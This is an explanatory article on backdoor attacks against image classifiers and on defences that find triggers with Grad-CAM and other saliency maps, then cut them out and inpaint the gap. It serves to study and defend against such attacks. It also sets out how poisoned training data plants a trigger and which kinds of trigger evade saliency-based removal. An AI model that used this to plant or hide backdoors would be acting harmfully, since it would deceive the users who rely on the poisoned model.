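# Locating and removing backdoor triggers from inputs with Grad-CAM and other saliency maps

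## Backdoor triggers and the conditions for removing them from inputs

A backdoor attack plants a hidden rule in a machine-learning model. The model classifies ordinary inputs about as well as a clean model, but when an input contains a secret pattern, called the trigger, the model returns an answer the attacker chose beforehand. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, where the trigger can be as simple as a sticker on a road sign.

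One family of defences leaves the model unchanged and modifies its inputs. For each image, the defence computes a saliency map, which estimates how much each part of the image drove the prediction. It treats the highest-scoring region as a suspected trigger, cuts it out, fills the gap with plausible content and classifies the repaired image. The early defences of this kind computed their maps with Grad-CAM, which weights each feature map of a convolutional layer by the average gradient of the class score and then combines the maps. A feature map is a grid of numbers recording where in the image the network responded to a particular feature.

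### How an attacker plants a backdoor

The standard recipe comes from *BadNets* (2017), by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg. The attacker takes a random share of the training images, stamps a small pattern on copies of them, labels the copies with the class the attacker wants (the target class) and adds them to the training set. Training then runs as usual. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, write the objective as a sum over the benign set $D_b$ and the poisoned set $D_p$, which for this recipe comes to

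$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)\in D_b} L(f_\theta(x),y) + \sum_{(\tilde{x},t)\in D_p} L(f_\theta(\tilde{x}),t)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, $L$ is the training loss, $\tilde{x}$ is an image with the trigger on it and $t$ is the target class. The network can make both sums small because ordinary images almost never contain the trigger, so reducing one sum rarely increases the other. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) notes that if the trigger were common among ordinary inputs, no model could be accurate on both tasks.

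Gu and colleagues put a backdoor in a traffic sign detector, using 8,612 US road images with three classes: stop, speed limit and warning signs. They tested three triggers placed on the sign: a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. They relabelled stop signs carrying a trigger as speed limits. The trained network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed limits, and the other two triggers succeeded slightly more often. They then photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note on it, and the network classified it as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

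An ordinary accuracy test misses the backdoor because the test images carry no sticker. In the scenario Gu and colleagues considered, a user sends a network design to an outside trainer and accepts the trained weights if their accuracy on a private held-out set reaches some target. The baseline sign detector, which had no backdoor, averaged 90.0% on clean images, compared with 89.3% for the yellow-square network, 90.2% for the flower network and 87.1% for the bomb network. The bomb network's accuracy on speed-limit signs was 76.3%, against 88.3% for the baseline. A user who knew the baseline accuracy for each class might have become suspicious of the bomb network, but one with only an overall target probably would not.

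An attacker can plant a backdoor with few images. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) added 57 altered photographs to a face recognition training set of around 600,000. The trained network then misidentified more than 90% of test faces wearing a particular pair of purple sunglasses as the target person. The attacker in this experiment knew neither the network's design nor the rest of the training data.

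### Why repair the input

Guo and colleagues sort attackers by how much of the training they control. Chen and colleagues' attacker has partial control and can only add samples. An attacker with full control trains the model and can alter the data, the labels and the loss function, while the victim sees only the finished model. The removal defences mostly assume this harder case, in which the attacker can give the trigger any shape, size and appearance, and the defender can act only when inputs arrive.

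Such a defender could reject suspicious inputs. That might work for a photo-sorting service, but a car approaching a stop sign needs a usable input in time to respond. Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2019) designed *Februus* for systems like the car's, which often cannot discard an input.

Retraining the model is the other obvious remedy. It takes data that the defender may not hold, and it goes best when the defender knows the trigger, which the attacker keeps secret. Light retraining on clean data does not reliably help either. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored US sign network, kept its convolutional layers, and retrained the remaining layers from scratch on clean Swedish signs. The result scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% when the signs carried the old trigger. An honest network put through the same retraining went from 72.7% to only 70.2%. So the backdoor came through weakened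 but alive. (This is a test of one popular kind of retraining, which leaves untouched the layers where much of the backdoor may sit; it does not rule out that a full retraining on clean data would work.)

Repairing the input avoids both problems but leaves the backdoor in the model. The defence therefore has to process every image for as long as the model is in use, and any trigger it misses will activate the backdoor. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) criticises prediction-time defences in general for adding latency and raising false alarms.

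### The procedure in four steps

Take the stop sign with the yellow sticker.

1. Map. The defender runs the image through the model, gets "speed limit", and computes which parts of the image drove that prediction. The sticker should score highest.
2. Mask. The defender sets a removal threshold, and every pixel with a saliency above it joins the mask, the set of pixels marked for removal.
3. Test (optional). The defender pastes the masked region onto clean images of other things and counts how many of them turn into speed limits. A trigger should convert most of them and a harmless piece of road sign very few. This is the transplant test.
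4. Removal and restoration. The defender deletes the masked pixels, fills the hole by inpainting (generating plausible content from the surroundings) and classifies the result, which with luck is now "stop".

Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018) developed the first three steps in *SentiNet*, using Grad-CAM to produce the map, but stopped at detection. They observed that, because the malicious object is small, a model shown only the rest of the image might recover the true class. Februus (Doan and colleagues, preprint 2019, published 2020) builds a defence on that possibility. It keeps the Grad-CAM map, omits the transplant test, and adds removal and inpainting. The removed region is inpainted because leaving a hole in the image could reduce the classifier's performance by as much as 10%.

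Februus cuts the most salient region out of every image without first testing whether the image carries a trigger. In a clean image of a stop sign, that region is likely to be part of the stop sign.

### Conditions for the basic method

A trigger can be cut out of an input only if it is localized, meaning confined to one or a few small regions. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li et al., 2020) adds that the trigger must be large enough, as well as compact, for the saliency map to pick it up.

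The trigger must also dominate the prediction. This is nearly guaranteed for a trigger meant to work on any image, because the sticker has to outweigh everything about the sign that indicates "stop". Anything that outweighs the rest of the image should stand out in a saliency map. There is some direct evidence for this in the last convolutional layer, which Grad-CAM usually uses. When Gu and colleagues averaged that layer's activity in a backdoored sign detector, they found three groups of neurons that fired only when the trigger was present.

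The defender needs white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights and gradients. Someone who sees only the model's outputs through a paid prediction API cannot compute Grad-CAM.

Last, the defender needs clean images of the relevant kind to train the inpainting model. These can be unlabelled, which makes them easier to collect, and Doan and colleagues present this as a main advantage over methods that clean the model. However, the defender still needs labelled test images to choose the removal threshold, because Doan and colleagues set it by checking how much the defence lowers accuracy on a held-out test set. They assume that the defender already has such a set to verify the model on delivery, which seems reasonable for most buyers of a model.

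These conditions can also hold for adversarial patches, which are printed patterns that an attacker computes to fool a model that has no backdoor. Like a backdoor trigger, a patch sits in one small region and works on many different images. Chou and colleagues therefore group the two as "localized universal attacks" and run the same detector against both. An attacker who plants a backdoor can choose an ordinary object as the trigger in advance, such as a yellow Post-it note or a pair of shop-bought sunglasses, whereas a patch must use whatever pattern the model is already weak against.

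### Trigger types and the conditions they break

A patch trigger, such as the yellow sticker, satisfies the conditions on the trigger, and the basic method was designed for it. Accessories such as the purple sunglasses are also localized, but they are harder to handle because the inpainting model has to generate new eyes once the sunglasses are removed, and the eyes matter in face recognition.

An overlay trigger spreads over the whole image. Chen and colleagues mixed a fixed picture $k$ into each image $x$ as

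$$\alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$$

with a cartoon cat or random noise for $k$ and a blend ratio $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. A small $\alpha$ in the training images keeps the pattern hard to see, and a larger one at the time of attack makes it work more often. Every pixel carries a little of the signal, so the trigger is not localized, and a mask large enough to hold it would hold the entire image.

It is the spread that breaks the method here, more than the faintness. Li and colleagues blended a square of 20 by 20 pixels into images of 224 by 224 at 10% strength, so that the trigger touched less than 1% of the area, and Grad-CAM still pointed to the right corner. (They show this on example images and do not report a rate.)

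Warp triggers add no pattern at all. *WaNet* (2021) slightly bends the whole image with a smooth deformation that people have trouble noticing but networks learn easily. Cutting out one region leaves the rest of the image warped. Chen and colleagues thought whole-image triggers were of limited practical use, since an attacker can rarely alter everything a camera sees, but *WaNet* claims that its warp can also work in physical attacks.

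Sample-specific triggers differ from one input to the next. Li and colleagues define this property formally as $T(G(x_i)) \neq T(G(x_j))$ for any two different images, where $T(G(x))$ is the trigger that the attacker's generator $G$ puts into image $x$. Their generator is a network that hides a short text string, such as the target class's name, in the image as faint noise whose form depends on the image. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, also train a generator, and require during training that a trigger made for one image fail on another.

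Triggers that vary between images defeat the transplant test, which relies on triggers being reusable. It is less clear whether they also prevent removal. Li and colleagues report that Grad-CAM fails to find their triggers, but those triggers also cover the whole image, so the failure may be due to the spread alone. A trigger that changed its appearance from image to image but stayed in one corner could, in principle, still be removed by cutting out that corner.

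A trigger designed to be sample-specific can also work on other images. Li and colleagues took triggers made for one test image and added them to another. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, a large collection of object photographs, the attack's success rate fell from 99.5% to 23.3%. On face photographs it fell only from 100% to 98.1%, perhaps because faces resemble each other. The noise was therefore practically a universal trigger for the face photographs, though it was still spread across the image.

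A semantic trigger is a feature that the scene already contains, so the attacker does not need to modify the input. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* gives a rare car colour as an example, and *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) lists green cars, cars with racing stripes, and cars in front of a wall with vertical stripes. The trigger region may be compact and the saliency map may locate it correctly, but removing the green region also removes the car that the model should classify. The striped wall is easier to remove because the car can stay in the image.

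### Counting success

Three numbers measure how well a removal defence works. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that the model still assigns to the target class. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without a trigger that the model classifies correctly with the defence running. Restored accuracy is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to their true label after removal and inpainting.

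The attack success rate should be computed only on images from outside the target class, as Guo and colleagues do. If the target class is speed limit, a stickered speed-limit sign that the model classifies as a speed limit is no evidence of an attack. Abbasi and colleagues write the formula without that exclusion, so with three equally common classes of sign, a flawless defence would still show an attack success rate of about 33%. Papers also differ in what they count as a successful attack. Chen and colleagues count a prediction only when the model gives it a probability above 0.85.

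Suppose a defender has 100 stop signs with the sticker and 100 clean signs, of which 40 are stop signs, 30 are speed limit signs and 30 are warning signs. The counts below are invented. The last column shows the results of a defence that paints every image grey, which this model happens to classify as "warning".

| | No defence | Removal and inpainting | Whole image grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stickered stop signs classified as speed limit | 94 | 3 | 0 |
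| Stickered stop signs classified as stop | 5 | 88 | 0 |
| Stickered stop signs classified as warning | 1 | 9 | 100 |
| Clean signs classified correctly | 90 | 88 | 30 |

Removal and inpainting lowers the attack success rate from 94% to 3%, with a restored accuracy of 88% and a clean accuracy of 88%. The nine signs that became warnings are also failures of the repair, but they are not included in the attack success rate. Painting the image grey lowers the attack success rate to 0%, but it restores no stop signs and the model classifies clean signs correctly only when they are warnings. The rate is 0% only because the model does not classify a grey image as "speed limit". If it did, the rate would be 100%.

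## Computing the saliency map

Grad-CAM computes its map for one class at a time. It needs one forward pass through the network and part of a backward pass, so it is fast enough for a defender to run on every input.

### From a class score to a map

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2017) builds the saliency map from the feature maps of one convolutional layer. Here $A^k$ is the $k$-th feature map, $Z$ is the number of cells in it, and $y^c$ is the network's score for class $c$ before the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

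Backpropagation gives a gradient for every cell of every feature map. The gradient measures how fast the class score would rise if the value in that cell rose. Grad-CAM averages these gradients over the whole feature map to get a single weight:

$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

A positive weight means that the feature counts towards class $c$, and a negative one that it counts against. The method multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds up the results and sets negative values to zero (the ReLU function):

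$$L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k^cA^k\Big)$$

The ReLU sets negative cells to zero because they probably belong to other classes. Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps made without it sometimes highlighted more than the target class. Dividing the map by its largest value then scales it to between 0 and 1, and bilinear interpolation enlarges it to the size of the image, filling the pixels between cell centres with weighted averages of the nearest cells.

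Suppose that a tiny network classifies the stop sign with the yellow sticker in the bottom right corner of the image. Its last convolutional layer has two feature maps, the first responding mainly to the sticker and the second to the sign:

$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\0&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The network predicts "speed limit". If the gradients of that score over the four cells of $A^1$ are 0.2, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.9, their average gives a weight of 0.5. Let the weight of $A^2$ be −0.2. The weighted sum is

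$$0.5A^1-0.2A^2=\begin{pmatrix}-0.4&0.8\\-0.2&2.0\end{pmatrix}$$

The ReLU turns this into $\begin{pmatrix}0&0.8\\0&2.0\end{pmatrix}$, and dividing by 2.0 gives $\begin{pmatrix}0&0.4\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$. The bottom right quarter of the image, where the sticker is, scores highest.

Dividing by the maximum discards the absolute strength of the evidence. A clean image also gets a peak of exactly 1 (unless the ReLU has set every cell to zero), so a defender cannot tell from the height of the peak whether a trigger is present.

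The average gradient is an exact weight in one kind of network. In many designs the last convolutional layer feeds straight into an average over each feature map and then a linear layer, so that, leaving out a constant,

$$y^c=\sum_k w_k^c\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_jA^k_{ij}$$

The gradient is then $w_k^c/Z$ in every cell, so averaging loses nothing. Before the ReLU, the map splits the class score exactly among the locations in the image, up to a constant factor that the division by the maximum removes. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, has this design. Older networks such as VGG-16 and AlexNet put several fully connected layers on top. In these networks the gradient differs from cell to cell, so the average is only an approximation. If those layers respond to a feature in one corner and ignore it elsewhere, the gradient is large in a few cells and the average dilutes it.

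### Why the trigger lights up

A backdoor has to connect some feature of the trigger to the target class. That feature is active only where the trigger is, and increasing its activation raises the target class's score. Grad-CAM multiplies a feature's activation by its effect on the class score, so the trigger's location gets a high value when the defender computes the map for the predicted class, which is the target class in a successful attack.

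The map for the true class uses the same feature maps with different weights. In the example, the sticker lowers the score for "stop" and the sign raises it, so the weights might be −0.3 and 0.6. The weighted sum is then $\begin{pmatrix}1.2&0\\0.6&-1.2\end{pmatrix}$, and the final map is $\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.5&0\end{pmatrix}$. The sticker's corner, which had the highest value in the map for the predicted class, is zero in this one. A defender does not know the true class when the image arrives, but needs only the predicted class.

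*Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) computed saliency maps for the target class and the true class, using an AlexNet trained on German traffic signs, with a small square as the trigger. On triggered images, the backdoored network's map for the target class highlighted the trigger, and its map for the true class looked different. Adding the trigger barely changed a clean network's maps, so the backdoored network's map did not highlight the square merely because it was conspicuous. The evidence is a single figure of example images, with no count of how often the pattern held.

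The same researchers also found that the trigger raised the largest activation values in the last convolutional layer the most. Removing the neurons with the highest values reduced the attack success rate from 81.6% to 48.4% and accuracy on clean images from 96.9% to 95.2%. The backdoor evidently depended on these neurons for much of its effect.

*Beyond Small Patches* (2026) shows similar saliency maps for traffic signs and ten ImageNet classes. The maps centre on the object in clean images and shift towards the trigger when one is present. When an image contains several triggers, the saliency can scatter around the patches, which makes it harder to treat one highlighted region as the whole trigger.

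### Layer, resolution and class score

Selvaraju and colleagues recommend computing Grad-CAM maps from the last convolutional layer. Its features correspond to meaningful things such as object parts, and it retains their locations, which the fully connected layers lose. When they used earlier layers of a ResNet, the maps became worse at separating one class from another.

Computing the map at the last convolutional layer limits its resolution. For an input of 224 by 224 pixels, this layer has 14 by 14 cells in VGG-16, each covering 16 by 16 pixels, and 7 by 7 cells in ResNet-50, each covering 32 by 32 pixels. A sticker of 20 by 20 pixels is smaller than one ResNet-50 cell and may also straddle the border between two or four of them. Enlarging the map by interpolation spreads the peak into neighbouring cells. The enlarged map contains no more information than the original 49 values, even though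 it looks smooth and detailed. An earlier layer would give a sharper outline, but it might also outline parts of the image that have little to do with the target class.

The defender must also choose between the raw score and the softmax probability. The original method uses the raw score. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, tried both on networks with known triggers and found that Grad-CAM and a related method tended to locate the trigger better from probabilities. The gradient of a probability $p_c$ suggests why:

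$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial A}=p_c\Big(\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A}-\sum_jp_j\frac{\partial y^j}{\partial A}\Big)$$

The subtraction removes whatever raises all the likely classes together and leaves what favours class $c$ over the others. But backdoored models often give the target class a probability $p_c$ close to 1, which brings the whole expression close to zero. Rescaling fixes the map only if the computer can represent such small values accurately. The difference between the two choices also shrank as the number of classes grew, so it may hardly matter for a classifier with a thousand classes.

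### Other ways to compute the map

The plain input gradient, $\partial y^c/\partial x$, measures how the score responds to each pixel rather than to the feature maps. It has full resolution, but it describes only very small changes to the image and tends to be noisy. SmoothGrad reduces the noise by averaging the maps of many copies of the image with random noise added. Yang and colleagues found that gradient methods located triggers better when they ignored the sign of the gradient.

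Guided backpropagation produces cleaner pictures by discarding negative gradients during the backward pass, but it does not separate classes well. Selvaraju and colleagues show a photograph of a cat and a dog for which the "cat" and "dog" maps are nearly identical. On a stickered stop sign, such a map could mix the evidence for "speed limit" with the evidence for "stop". Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the enlarged Grad-CAM map, which keeps the fine detail in the region that Grad-CAM highlights.

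Integrated gradients compare the image $x$ with a baseline $\bar x$, usually a black image, and add up the gradients along the straight path between them:

$$E_i=(x_i-\bar x_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial y^c(\bar x+a(x-\bar x))}{\partial x_i}\,da$$

Integrated gradients helps when a feature has already pushed the class score so high that the gradient at $x$ is close to zero. However, it multiplies each pixel's average gradient by $x_i-\bar x_i$, which is zero at every black pixel if the baseline is black. A pure black sticker used as a backdoor trigger therefore gets zero saliency, however strongly it affects the prediction. Averaging over several baselines avoids this.

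The method also works on text. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), integrated gradients put most of the score on "cf", a nonsense word planted as the trigger at the start of the input. A second backdoor responded to the length of the text. For that one, the scores rose around and after the point where the input became long enough to activate the backdoor, so there was no single word to remove.

Chattopadhay and colleagues proposed Grad-CAM++ in 2018 for images with several objects of the same class. It replaces the plain average of the gradients with a weighted sum of the positive ones, so the cells that matter most have more influence. In principle, this should help locate a trigger that covers few cells or appears in several places. The two main comparisons on planted triggers do not include Grad-CAM++, so this advantage is a guess.

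Occlusion uses only the model's outputs, not its gradients. The defender slides a blank window over the image, classifies each altered copy and records how far the class score drops. If the window covers a trigger, the score for the attacker's target class should fall sharply. With a window of 32 by 32 pixels moving 16 pixels at a time, an image of 224 by 224 pixels takes 169 classifications. Feature ablation is similar but blanks out fixed groups of pixels. LIME also uses only outputs. It hides random combinations of regions, fits a simple linear model to the results and uses that model's coefficients as the region scores.

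Selvaraju and colleagues observed that Grad-CAM maps looked much like occlusion maps but took a small fraction of the computation. They also used Grad-CAM and input gradients with VGG-16 to draw boxes around ordinary objects in ImageNet. The boxes were wrong for 56.5% of images with Grad-CAM and 61.1% with input gradients. Triggers are usually much smaller than these objects and sit away from them, so Grad-CAM may not be the better method for locating triggers.

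### Overlap with planted triggers

A backdoor lets researchers partly check a saliency map, because they know where the trigger is and that it changes the prediction. With an ordinary photograph, nobody knows exactly which pixels the network relied on. Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, tested seven saliency methods this way on 36 backdoored networks trained on ImageNet. Half of the networks had one target class, and their trigger was a grey-scale square with sides of 20, 40 or 60 pixels, either in the bottom right corner or at a random position. The other half had eight target classes, each with its own trigger.

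Researchers computed the map for each of 100 test images, ran an edge detector over it and drew the smallest rectangle that covered all the edges. They scored this rectangle in two main ways. Intersection over union divides the area the rectangle shares with the true trigger by the total area the two cover, so 1 is a perfect match. The recovery rate is the share of images that return to their true class after the researchers copy the original, trigger-free pixels back into the rectangle. A real defender doesn't have the original and must inpaint the rectangle instead, so the recovery rate probably overestimates the accuracy a defender could restore.

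The table gives simple means of the published figures over the six single-target networks of each design. Each cell lists intersection over union first, then the recovery rate.

| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradients | 0.43 / 0.68 | 0.38 / 0.67 | 0.59 / 0.87 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.50 / 0.70 | 0.52 / 0.78 | 0.46 / 0.72 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.26 / 0.39 | 0.45 / 0.88 | 0.23 / 0.52 |
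| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.54 / 0.72 | 0.58 / 0.88 | 0.41 / 0.62 |
| Occlusion | 0.35 / 0.44 | 0.38 / 0.60 | 0.39 / 0.71 |
| Feature ablation | 0.43 / 0.64 | 0.38 / 0.75 | 0.38 / 0.73 |
| LIME | 0.44 / 0.81 | 0.44 / 0.85 | 0.42 / 0.79 |

Grad-CAM's performance depends heavily on the network. It ties for the best recovery rate in the table on ResNet-50 and has the worst on VGG-16. Lin and colleagues explain that its rectangle covered the whole trigger on ResNet-50 but only a small area inside the trigger on the other two networks. ResNet-50 is also the only one of the three where the average gradient is an exact weight, which may partly explain the difference.

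The two scores can differ sharply. On ResNet-50 with a 20-by-20-pixel trigger in the corner, Grad-CAM had an intersection over union of only 0.16 but a recovery rate of 1.00. A rectangle of about 50 by 50 pixels around the trigger would produce this result, since 400 divided by 2,500 is 0.16. Such a rectangle would successfully remove the trigger, but it would cover about 5% of the image, and most of what it removed would be harmless.

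Missing a few trigger pixels does more damage than covering a few extra pixels. In an AlexNet example from Lin and colleagues, the rectangle matched the trigger almost perfectly, but the few trigger pixels left outside it still produced the target class. On VGG-16, input gradients traced only the border of large triggers. Occlusion did poorly when the trigger was at a random position, because its window moves in fixed steps and may never line up with the trigger. With a 60-pixel trigger on ResNet-50, occlusion's recovery rate was 0.92 when the trigger was in the corner and 0.15 when it was at random positions.

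LIME had the best recovery rate on 14 of the 18 networks with eight targets. Lin and colleagues conclude that one of the seven methods, LIME, can reveal the entire trigger region. This overstates LIME's performance, because its intersection over union never exceeded 0.57 on the single-target networks. Some of the eight-target results also look fragile. For two of those networks, every recovery rate is a multiple of 1/4 or 1/7, which suggests that the rates were computed from only a handful of images.

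The rectangle itself affects the ranking, because a stray speck far from the trigger enlarges it, which hurts detailed, noisy maps more than smooth ones. Yang and colleagues avoided this in their benchmark, BackX, by directly replacing a growing percentage of the highest-scoring pixels and measuring how fast the attack success rate fell. They also measured what share of the replaced pixels belonged to the trigger. Their main networks were trained on two sets of small images and on ImageNet, with a half-transparent watermark as the trigger, and classified at least 99.8% of triggered images as the target class.

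One comparison tested nine methods, not including occlusion or LIME, and reports the results as curves. Methods based on input gradients or integrated gradients generally beat Grad-CAM and the related FullGrad, and Guided Grad-CAM did much better than Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM's results varied with the network design. This kind of scoring puts coarse maps at a disadvantage because they use much of their limited number of pixels on the area around the trigger. All nine methods were better at lowering the target class's score than at restoring the true class's score.

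Surprisingly, more opaque watermark triggers were not easier to find. Yang and colleagues suggest that a network can learn a clear trigger by adjusting its weights less, but they did not test this directly. The result is consistent with Li and colleagues' experiment, in which Grad-CAM located a corner square at only 10% strength.

On this evidence, Grad-CAM is a reasonable first choice for a ResNet but a poor one for VGG-16 or AlexNet. A defender can test it on their own network with little effort by training a backdoor with a known trigger into a copy and measuring how often the saliency map covers the trigger.

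### Whether the map depends on the model

A sticker has sharp edges and a uniform colour, so a method that only outlined conspicuous shapes would score well in an overlap test without revealing anything about the backdoor. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests that can detect this problem. One replaces the network's trained weights with random values, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compares the maps before and after. The other trains a network on images with shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them, and compares its maps with those of one trained on the correct labels. If the maps hardly differ, they cannot be showing what the network learned.

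Maps from input gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially, so both methods passed. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed the first test because their maps stayed the same even after every layer had been randomized. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

With integrated gradients, a bird's outline remained visible in the map after several blocks of an ImageNet network had been randomized, because the method multiplies the gradients by the image and so keeps some of the image's structure. But the signs of the scores were scrambled. Spearman rank correlation, which compares how two maps order the pixels, fell to about zero when Adebayo and colleagues took the signs into account and stayed high when they ignored them. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found a correlation near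 zero as soon as the last layer was randomized.

Whether Grad-CAM passes depends partly on how one compares the maps. On one measure of visual similarity, its maps changed as little as those of guided backpropagation, perhaps because any two smooth, coarse maps look alike on such a measure.

Guided backpropagation fails the randomisation test, yet in the overlap studies it matched the trigger more closely than Grad-CAM on all three network designs. Edge detection could explain the closer match, and Lin and colleagues could not rule this out because they scored the maps only on backdoored networks. A useful control would show a clean network the same sticker and check whether the method still highlights it. Xu and colleagues' figure comes close to this control for Grad-CAM, and in it the clean network's map did not highlight the sticker.

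*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, accepts that methods which fail the tests cannot help users understand a model, even if they do well on other measures. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) partly disagrees, arguing that the outcome depends on the images. If a picture contains one object, even a random network may produce a map that outlines it. When the paper used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed. A stop sign with a sticker is much closer to those images, since the sticker alone determines the backdoored prediction. Guided Grad-CAM may therefore be usable for sharpening a region that plain Grad-CAM has already found, but the randomisation results make it risky to use for finding the region.

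A map that passes these tests responds to the weights but may still miss the trigger. An attacker who controls training can make the map point elsewhere.

### Vision transformers

A vision transformer has no final convolutional layer. It cuts the image into square patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers called a token. Attention then passes information between tokens by giving each one a weighted mixture of the others. Many of these models predict the class from an extra token called the class token.

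To apply Grad-CAM to a vision transformer, defenders usually arrange the patch tokens in their original grid and treat each dimension of the token vectors as a feature map. With 16-pixel patches, a 224 by 224 image gives a 14 by 14 grid, the same size as in VGG-16. The defender has to use tokens from before the last attention step. After that step, the patch tokens no longer influence the class token, so their gradients are exactly zero and the map is blank. Even before it, earlier attention steps have mixed information between patches, so a token may carry traces of a trigger that lies in another patch.

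Attention weights can also serve as a saliency map. Transformers compute attention in several parallel units called heads, which normally focus on different things. *DetectViT* (2026) reports that a prominent localized trigger makes all the heads focus on one small region, whereas a faint trigger over the whole image affects the heads in different ways. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, also found that transformers process fixed patches differently from spread triggers. They could switch the backdoor's behaviour by changing the model's internal activations along one direction, but finding that direction required knowing the trigger.

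Some transformers produce saliency maps by design. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the randomisation test to one such model, and its maps changed greatly when the weights were randomised. This result is encouraging, but the test does not measure whether the maps find triggers.

*Understanding Backdoor Attacks in Scene Graph Generation via Global Context Pathway* (2026) measures attention on a known trigger in models that label the objects in a picture and the relations between them. Over 1,000 images, the share of attention inside the trigger region was 0.17% in a clean version of one model, OvSGTR, and 7.7% in the backdoored version. In the last layer of a second model, RelationFormer, the share was slightly lower in the backdoored version (0.57%) than in the clean one (0.63%). One layer earlier, it rose from 0.44% in the clean version to 15.3% in the backdoored one, so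 a defender who looked only at the last layer would have missed the trigger.

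## Choosing which pixels to remove

A saliency map gives each pixel a score, and the defender removes the pixels that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold removes more of the image.

### From scores to a mask

In the earlier example, the stickered stop sign had the map $\begin{pmatrix}0&0.4\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$. A threshold of 0.7 marks only the bottom right cell, where the sticker is. A threshold of 0.15 also marks the top right cell, so the defender removes half the image, including part of the stop sign.

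The smaller mask looks better here only if the sticker fits inside its cell. The feature map that responds to the sticker is also somewhat active in the top right cell. If the sticker's upper edge reaches into that cell, a threshold of 0.7 leaves part of the sticker in the image.

Enlarging the map moves the borders again. Suppose the image is 224 pixels wide, so each of the two columns covers 112 pixels. Along the bottom row, the enlarged map rises evenly from 0 at the centre of the left cell to 1 at the centre of the right one. It passes 0.7 about 134 pixels from the left edge, which is 22 pixels inside the sticker's cell, and 0.15 at about 73 pixels, which is 39 pixels outside it. On ResNet-50, whose cells are 32 pixels wide, the same shifts would be about 6 and 11 pixels, which is still a lot for a sticker 20 pixels wide.

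Every map is scaled to a peak of 1, so a threshold of 0.7 removes pixels from almost every image, including clean ones. If an image contains two triggers and the weaker one scores 0.6, the weaker one stays in the image. At the same threshold, a map spread over a whole object gives a larger mask than a map with a sharp peak.

### Masks that are too small or too large

A mask that is too small can leave enough of the trigger to activate the backdoor. In *Evolutionary Trigger Detection and Lightweight Model Repair Based Backdoor Defense*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2024) ran Februus on a VGG-16 face recogniser backdoored with a square trigger that the attacker had computed to excite particular neurons. The attack success rate fell only from 100% to 92.83%. They attribute this to the size of the square, which Grad-CAM did not highlight in full, so the rest still worked as a trigger. This fits Lin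 and colleagues' finding that Grad-CAM tended to cover a small area inside the trigger on VGG-16.

However, Februus has worked with VGG-16 on faces. Doan and colleagues used flag badges on shirts and a facial tattoo as triggers, and Februus reduced the attack success rate to 0.00%. The two experiments used different triggers and probably different thresholds, so comparing them does not show why the results differed.

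A mask that is too large removes content the model needs. *Beyond Small Patches* varied the limit on what proportion of the candidate regions its defence may remove, using ten ImageNet classes and a patch of 24 by 24 pixels. Raising this limit from 0.15 to 0.75 cut clean accuracy from 78.5% to 37.4%. The undefended model's clean accuracy was 79.1%. The attack success rate also rose, from 3.6% to 12.4%, possibly because the model was close to guessing on images with so much replaced content. Random guesses among ten classes would land on the target class about 10% of the time.

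### Calibrating the threshold on clean images

Februus has a "sensitivity parameter" that determines the size of the removed region. Doan and colleagues set it once for each task, before deployment. They run held-out clean images through the whole defence, including the inpainting, and choose the value that removes the largest region while reducing accuracy by less than 2%. For example, if thresholds of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 reduced accuracy by 0.3, 0.8, 1.6 and 2.9 points (invented figures), the defender would choose 0.7.

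The calibrated value was 0.7 for both CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and VGGFace2, a set of faces. It was 0.8 for the German traffic signs of GTSRB but 0.5 for the Belgian ones of BTSR, so a defender cannot simply copy a value from a similar task.

It is unclear whether a higher number removes more of the image or less. Doan and colleagues describe choosing the "maximum sensitivity value", which could mean that a higher number removes more. Zhou and colleagues treat the parameter as a threshold on the saliency map, so a higher number removes less and the calibration looks for the lowest threshold that passes. The second reading fits the usual procedure and is the one used in the invented example above. Anyone reusing the published values should confirm the direction in the code Doan and colleagues released, which has a separate script for each task.

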